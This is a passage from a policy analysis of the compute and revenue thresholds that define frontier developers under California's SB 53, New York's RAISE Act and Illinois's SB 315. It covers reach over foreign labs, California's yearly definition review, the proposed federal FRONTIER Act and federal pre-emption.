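### The size of each tier

The large tier probably has five members. It could have ten if Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, ByteDance and Alibaba have all started qualifying training runs, since each would enter the large tier directly. The smaller tier has no confirmed members and perhaps three plausible American ones, so the rules for smaller frontier developers may currently apply to nobody.

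Start-ups with more funding than revenue could join this group as computing becomes cheaper and investors keep funding new labs. The five labs with the most computing probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and cloud companies rent out much of the rest.

But a successful company may not stay in the smaller tier for long. If Zhipu's training compute grew from GLM-5's level at 4.5-fold a year, about the pace Epoch has measured among leading models, it would reach 10^26 operations around the end of November 2027. If its revenue kept growing at the 2025 rate of 132% a year, it would pass $500 million in 2027. Zhipu would be a smaller frontier developer for about a month before joining the large tier on 1 January 2028. MiniMax's revenue would also pass $500 million in 2027 if it kept growing at 159% a year.

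A lab that spends heavily on research and avoids selling products could stay in the smaller tier as long as investors were willing to fund it. The tier would therefore consist mostly of young start-ups, which would leave after a year or two, and research labs like Safe Superintelligence, which would stay much longer.

### Reach over foreign developers

A foreign company can be a frontier developer under either law. New York's act applies only to models with a connection to the state. SB 53 contains no territorial limit, but California courts generally presume that a state law does not govern conduct entirely outside the state. SB 53 would probably not apply if a Beijing lab punished a whistleblower in Beijing, but its duty to publish a transparency report would probably apply if the lab sold access to its model in San Francisco.

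New York's definition of a person covers companies and other "nongovernmental" organisations. A foreign government that trained a frontier model itself would therefore seem to fall outside the RAISE Act, though a state-owned company might not.

Chinese models have many American users. In mid-July 2026, according to Fortune, Chinese companies made the top five models and six of the top ten on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between AI models. The companies included Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. If one of them trained a frontier model and offered it the same way, the New York act would clearly apply to the model.

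Even when the law covers a company, a state has to bring the company before a court to enforce it. US constitutional law allows this when the company deliberately does business in the state and the case arises from that business. Selling subscriptions to Californians would probably be enough. In 2025 a federal appeals court let a Californian sue the Canadian company Shopify in California over the data it collected when he bought something online. Publishing weights for anyone to download creates a weaker connection to the state, because the developer may have no customers there.

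A foreign developer could also argue that a state has no right to regulate a model trained abroad. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that state AI laws may violate the Constitution by burdening trade between states, as Shen and Lim note. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law that restricts the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions in other states. A duty to publish a report before selling a model in California looks similar, since it is also a condition of selling there.

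Even if California or New York won, it would still have to collect the fine. Foreign courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, so the state would need to find assets in the United States. Alibaba runs data centres in California and Virginia, ByteDance has offices in California, and Tencent owns Riot Games, a video-game company in Los Angeles. The state might be able to seize the fined company's own assets, but a subsidiary does not automatically owe its parent's penalty. DeepSeek has no comparable American business, so a fine against it would be nearly unenforceable.

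In January 2026, John Eden, a lawyer at the firm BurgherGray, wrote that New York's act could cover Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Baidu, but that the state would have no practical way to obtain records or collect penalties from a developer with no presence in the United States. He worried that the act would burden American developers and leave their foreign competitors untouched.

Eden wrote before the March amendment, but the amendment added no means of enforcement abroad. His complaint has less force for now, though, because the independent Chinese labs he would have most reason to worry about appear to be below the compute threshold, so they would have no duties under the act even if they were based in New York. The large groups he names have more to lose because they have American business that a state could reach.

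A state could instead try to pressure the American companies that host foreign models, but neither law makes a host responsible for the developer's framework or reports. New York's daily registration penalty probably covers only developers. An American cloud company could probably keep offering a foreign lab's model without breaking either law, even if the lab ignored its duties.

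## How well do the two lines fit, and who can move them?

The 10^26 line still separates a few leading developers from nearly everyone else, but it stays fixed as training runs grow and developers learn to build capable models with less computing. The $500 million line fits its purpose less well because it measures revenue, while California legislators wanted it to identify developers with plenty of resources. Changing either number requires a new state law in both California and New York. A federal statute could displace both lines, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

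### The yearly review in California

Section 22757.14 of SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update three definitions. Under the targets the Legislature set, "frontier model" should cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced" frontier developers.

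The department has to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before it trains or deploys a model that the law will cover it;
- how simple that determination is;
- whether people outside the company can verify it.

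If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow, not just weigh it as a factor. The list of factors does not mention other states, so the department has no duty to keep California's lines the same as New York's.

The recommendations go to the Legislature, which can ignore them. If legislators acted on the first report in their 2027 session, an ordinary bill changing the definition would take effect on 1 January 2028. By then, at the 4.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured, the largest training runs would use 4.5 times as much compute as when the report came out.

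The California Department of Technology does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. Its web page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the statutory definitions and factors. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies must submit to the Legislature, lists due dates up to 2030 and showed no filed report in August 2026. It is unclear whether the department has held a formal consultation.

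New York's numbers are also in the statute, so the legislature and governor would have to amend the act to change them. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, but those rules cannot contradict the statute's numbers. A rule on how to count operations, for example, could still determine whether a developer near 10^26 is over the threshold.

### The lines against the review's criteria

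The table applies the review's criteria to the existing lines. The department has not published its own ratings, so these are judgments based on how each test works.

| Criterion | 10^26 operations | $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Federal and international alignment | Fair: the main federal bills use it, but the EU's line is ten times lower | Poor: the EU has no such line, and the leading federal bill uses different figures |
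| Early determination | Good: a developer can estimate the total before training | Fair: a fast-growing company may not know until the year ends |
| Simplicity | Fair: hard cases include synthetic data and shared runs | Good for most companies, poor where control of a lab is in doubt |
| Outside verification | Poor: most estimates for closed models are very uncertain | Good for listed companies, poor for private ones |

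Both weak points in the compute threshold come from the lack of a standard for counting compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes, and propose seven principles for a standard. The principles aim, among other things, to make the count harder to game and to avoid discouraging developers from reducing risk.

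SB 53 can slightly discourage safety training, because all fine-tuning counts toward the compute threshold, including fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that has used 9.9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 on safety training reaches 1.01 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier developer. It could avoid that by skipping the safety training.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares compute thresholds to the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000. Many people responded to that rule by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. A developer could similarly move work from the training run to generating synthetic data, which SB 53 probably does not count. The department could recommend adding a counting method to the definition of a frontier model, which would help with simplicity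 and verification.

### More models above a fixed line

The 10^26 compute threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market had crossed it then, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The article argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, citing Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

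That projection extends a trend, and the evidence since then is mixed. The largest run Epoch knew of in July 2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, a year after xAI released it. If the largest runs had kept growing 4.5-fold a year, one would have reached about 2 × 10^27 by then. Either growth slowed or the labs stopped revealing enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their runs, and we can't tell from the public figures which happened.

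A count of models also overstates the number of companies. Five developers that each train six qualifying models would account for all 30 models in the 2027 projection.

The Center for Data Innovation says a line that covers too much imposes a "compliance tax" of risk frameworks, audits and reporting duties. But in California, a start-up that crosses the line of 10^26 operations owes only the lighter duties.

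The complaint is stronger for a rich company outside the AI industry. Suppose the trend resumes and the largest runs reach 10^28 operations in 2027. A bank with $2 billion in revenue that trained a general-purpose model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would use about 1% as much compute as the leaders. It would still have to produce a full framework and regular risk summaries, although the legislators said in their findings that they wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems.

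### Capable models below it

Better training methods have the opposite effect. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A developer that needed 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 could reach the same ability with 10^26 in 2026, which is just short of the threshold, and with about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027. Developers with no duties under the law could then build models as capable as the one it covered in 2025. The best-documented Chinese models already show how much developers can do with 3% to 7% of the threshold.

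The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to get a capable model without a large training run, including distillation and quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it takes less computing to run. It also notes that newer reasoning models do much of their computing while answering questions. Two models with the same training total can therefore perform very differently depending on how much computing they use for each answer, which SB 53 does not count.

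The line can be too low for one purpose and too high for another at once. LawAI anticipated this in its comments on the draft report of California's expert working group, calling errors in both directions "a truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible, result". It also predicted that legislators would leave out any updating mechanism unless someone championed one. SB 53 does have one, but it produces only a recommendation.

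The department's instructions favor raising the line. It must aim the definition at models "at the frontier", and if the frontier means the largest training runs, it rises every year. To justify lowering the line, the department would have to define the frontier by what models can do. The legislators foresaw that models behind the frontier might become dangerous, but they left that to "additional legislation".

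### Spending without sales

The revenue test puts a lab with billions from investors and no sales in the smaller tier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, which had a $32 billion valuation. The post criticises an early federal draft under which such a lab would have had no duties. In California it would at least have the smaller tier's lighter duties.

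No lab is confirmed to be in this position, but Anthropic's low 2024 revenue would have kept it in the smaller tier throughout 2025 if SB 53 had been in force.

A spending test would fit the words "well-resourced" better than a revenue test. Companies could also tell earlier whether they meet it, because they set their own budgets, while their revenue depends on customers. But spending would be harder to verify, because private labs rarely publish their costs and companies can argue about which costs count as AI development.

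The revenue line also becomes outdated, though more slowly. At 3% inflation, $500 million in 2035 would buy what about $372 million bought in 2025. The revenue threshold in California's privacy act rises with consumer prices, but SB 53's does not. Growth in the industry matters more than inflation, though, and the threshold was already under 4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

### Proposals to change the lines

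The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, keeps the 10^26 line and replaces the revenue test. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes three tiers. Any developer above the compute line must provide transparency and incident reports. A "large" developer has $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, and must also publish a framework, register and be audited yearly. A "very large" developer has $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and must retain a licensed outside verifier for ongoing assessment.

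The next table assumes that a developer must meet both figures, as the post's wording suggests. All four hypothetical companies have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The spending covers three years.

| Company | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Lab with no revenue and $3 billion in AI spending | Smaller | Lowest tier |
| Lab with $400 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending | Smaller | Large |
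| Carmaker with $30 billion in revenue and $300 million in AI spending | Large | Lowest tier |
| Lab with $13 billion in revenue and $20 billion in AI spending | Large | Very large |

The spending test covers the lab with modest sales but not the carmaker, which is closer to what California's legislators said they wanted. A lab with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, with about the same duties as in California, although the author presents the bill as closing the loophole.

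The bill would apparently let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Canary Institute, which first published the post, wants the sponsors to reverse this so that officials could lower the threshold instead. The Center for Data Innovation worries mainly that the category will grow, and wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Sexton (2026) takes a middle position in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. He considers training compute a workable proxy for now but wants definitions that change over time and focus on capability.

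A capability test would match the danger better than the current lines do. It would do badly on California's criteria, though, because developers could not know in advance whether the law applied to them, and outsiders cannot test a model that a lab keeps private.

The EU combines the two approaches. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also amend the threshold without new legislation. A California version could keep 10^26 as the starting point and let a developer like the bank show that its model is far behind the leaders. That would help with models the line wrongly includes, but not with capable models below it.

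Another option is to base the rules less on models and more on companies. The Carnegie Endowment (June 2025) argued that criteria such as training compute may quickly go out of date, and that letting a regulator update them may not solve the problem. It proposed regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, just as American law already regulates companies in insurance and financial services, where risky products change quickly. This approach faces the California working group's objection that a company-size test can miss small companies with risky models.

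In their November 2026 report, Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Their warning about regulating too early or too late also applies to thresholds. They want evidence to guide later changes, but SB 53 will produce little of it about the compute line, because developers below the line do not have to report anything.

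Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Michael Chen now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 working group, is Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is at OpenAI. According to the report, they finished their work on it before moving. Their new jobs don't justify dismissing the argument, but they are a reason to look for independent support when the department consults industry.

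AEI's John Bailey argues that detailed rules cannot keep pace with AI. His argument also applies to the two thresholds, because 10^26 and $500 million are prescriptive numbers inside a transparency law. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the thresholds for creating a clear and narrow scope "for now", but says the definition of a frontier model could still be improved.

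California's politicians have shown less interest in the numbers than the think tanks have. CalMatters lists no change to either line among the recommendations of Newsom's expert panel in November. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the Legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. One of the panel's recommendations would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which could make it easier to check which developers the law covers. This computing is not the same as training compute, but developers would have to keep and reveal compute records, which SB 53 does not require.

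### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, with affiliates included. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its maximum penalties match New York's. Like California's law, it protects whistleblowers.

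Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits. They apply to large frontier developers and start in 2028, as the National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* explains. An outside auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, which smaller frontier developers don't have. The developer publishes a redacted summary, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive the full report.

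The two articles seem to conflict on when other duties start. The first gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports as well, and 1 January 2027 only for the disclosure statements and the ban on false statements. The second gives the 2028 date only for the audits. A developer should check the act before relying on the later date.

The Illinois audits make crossing the revenue line more consequential. A lab whose revenue grows from $480 million to $520 million in 2027 will need an auditor in 2028 as well as a framework. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, but Californians will be able to read the Illinois summaries for the same companies.

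Three states use the same numbers, so changing them in only one would create a mismatch. If California moved its revenue line to $1 billion, a lab with $700 million in revenue would be in the smaller tier there and the large tier in New York and Illinois. It would still have to write a framework for those two states, so California's change would save it little.

### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Section 5(e) of SB 53 excludes anything that federal law pre-empts, and section 5(a) keeps the rest of the act in force.

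The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

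The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws. Colorado retreated before any court had ruled on the question in its case, replacing its law in May 2026 while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. California's governor, by contrast, has been asking for stricter rules.

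Congress is the more serious threat to the two tiers. As introduced, section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

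Under that version, the federal tiers would replace most of the state ones. California's requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports would no longer apply, and neither, probably, would its requirement for quarterly summaries. Its whistleblower rules fall outside the three areas, and the federal bill has no whistleblower rules. The 10^26 line would then remain in California's Labor Code to determine which employers those rules bind, and the $500 million line would determine only who must run an anonymous reporting channel.

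The July bill also had no severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down part of it. The post warns that a court could strike down the federal transparency duties but leave the ban on state rules in place, so developers would face neither federal duties nor state rules.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different approach, floor pre-emption, which would keep state laws more protective than the federal act and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had not been released.

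"More protective" is hard to apply when the laws use different tiers. If the new bill keeps the July figures, California's rules would be stricter than the federal ones for the carmaker in the table and weaker for the lab with $400 million in revenue. A court or agency could compare the laws as a whole, duty by duty, or company by company, and get different answers. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would count as less protective than the bill's 72 hours under every method except the first.

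*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. His worry about states adopting different definitions matters little for these two tiers, because California, New York and Illinois define them almost identically, although their deadlines, audits and registration rules differ. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a provision that would block state rules for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

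None of this is likely to happen quickly. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. If President Trump vetoed a bill with binding rules, supporters would need at least 11 senators and up to 40 representatives from outside the Democratic majority. A bill that only displaced state laws would have to pass a Democratic House, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws.
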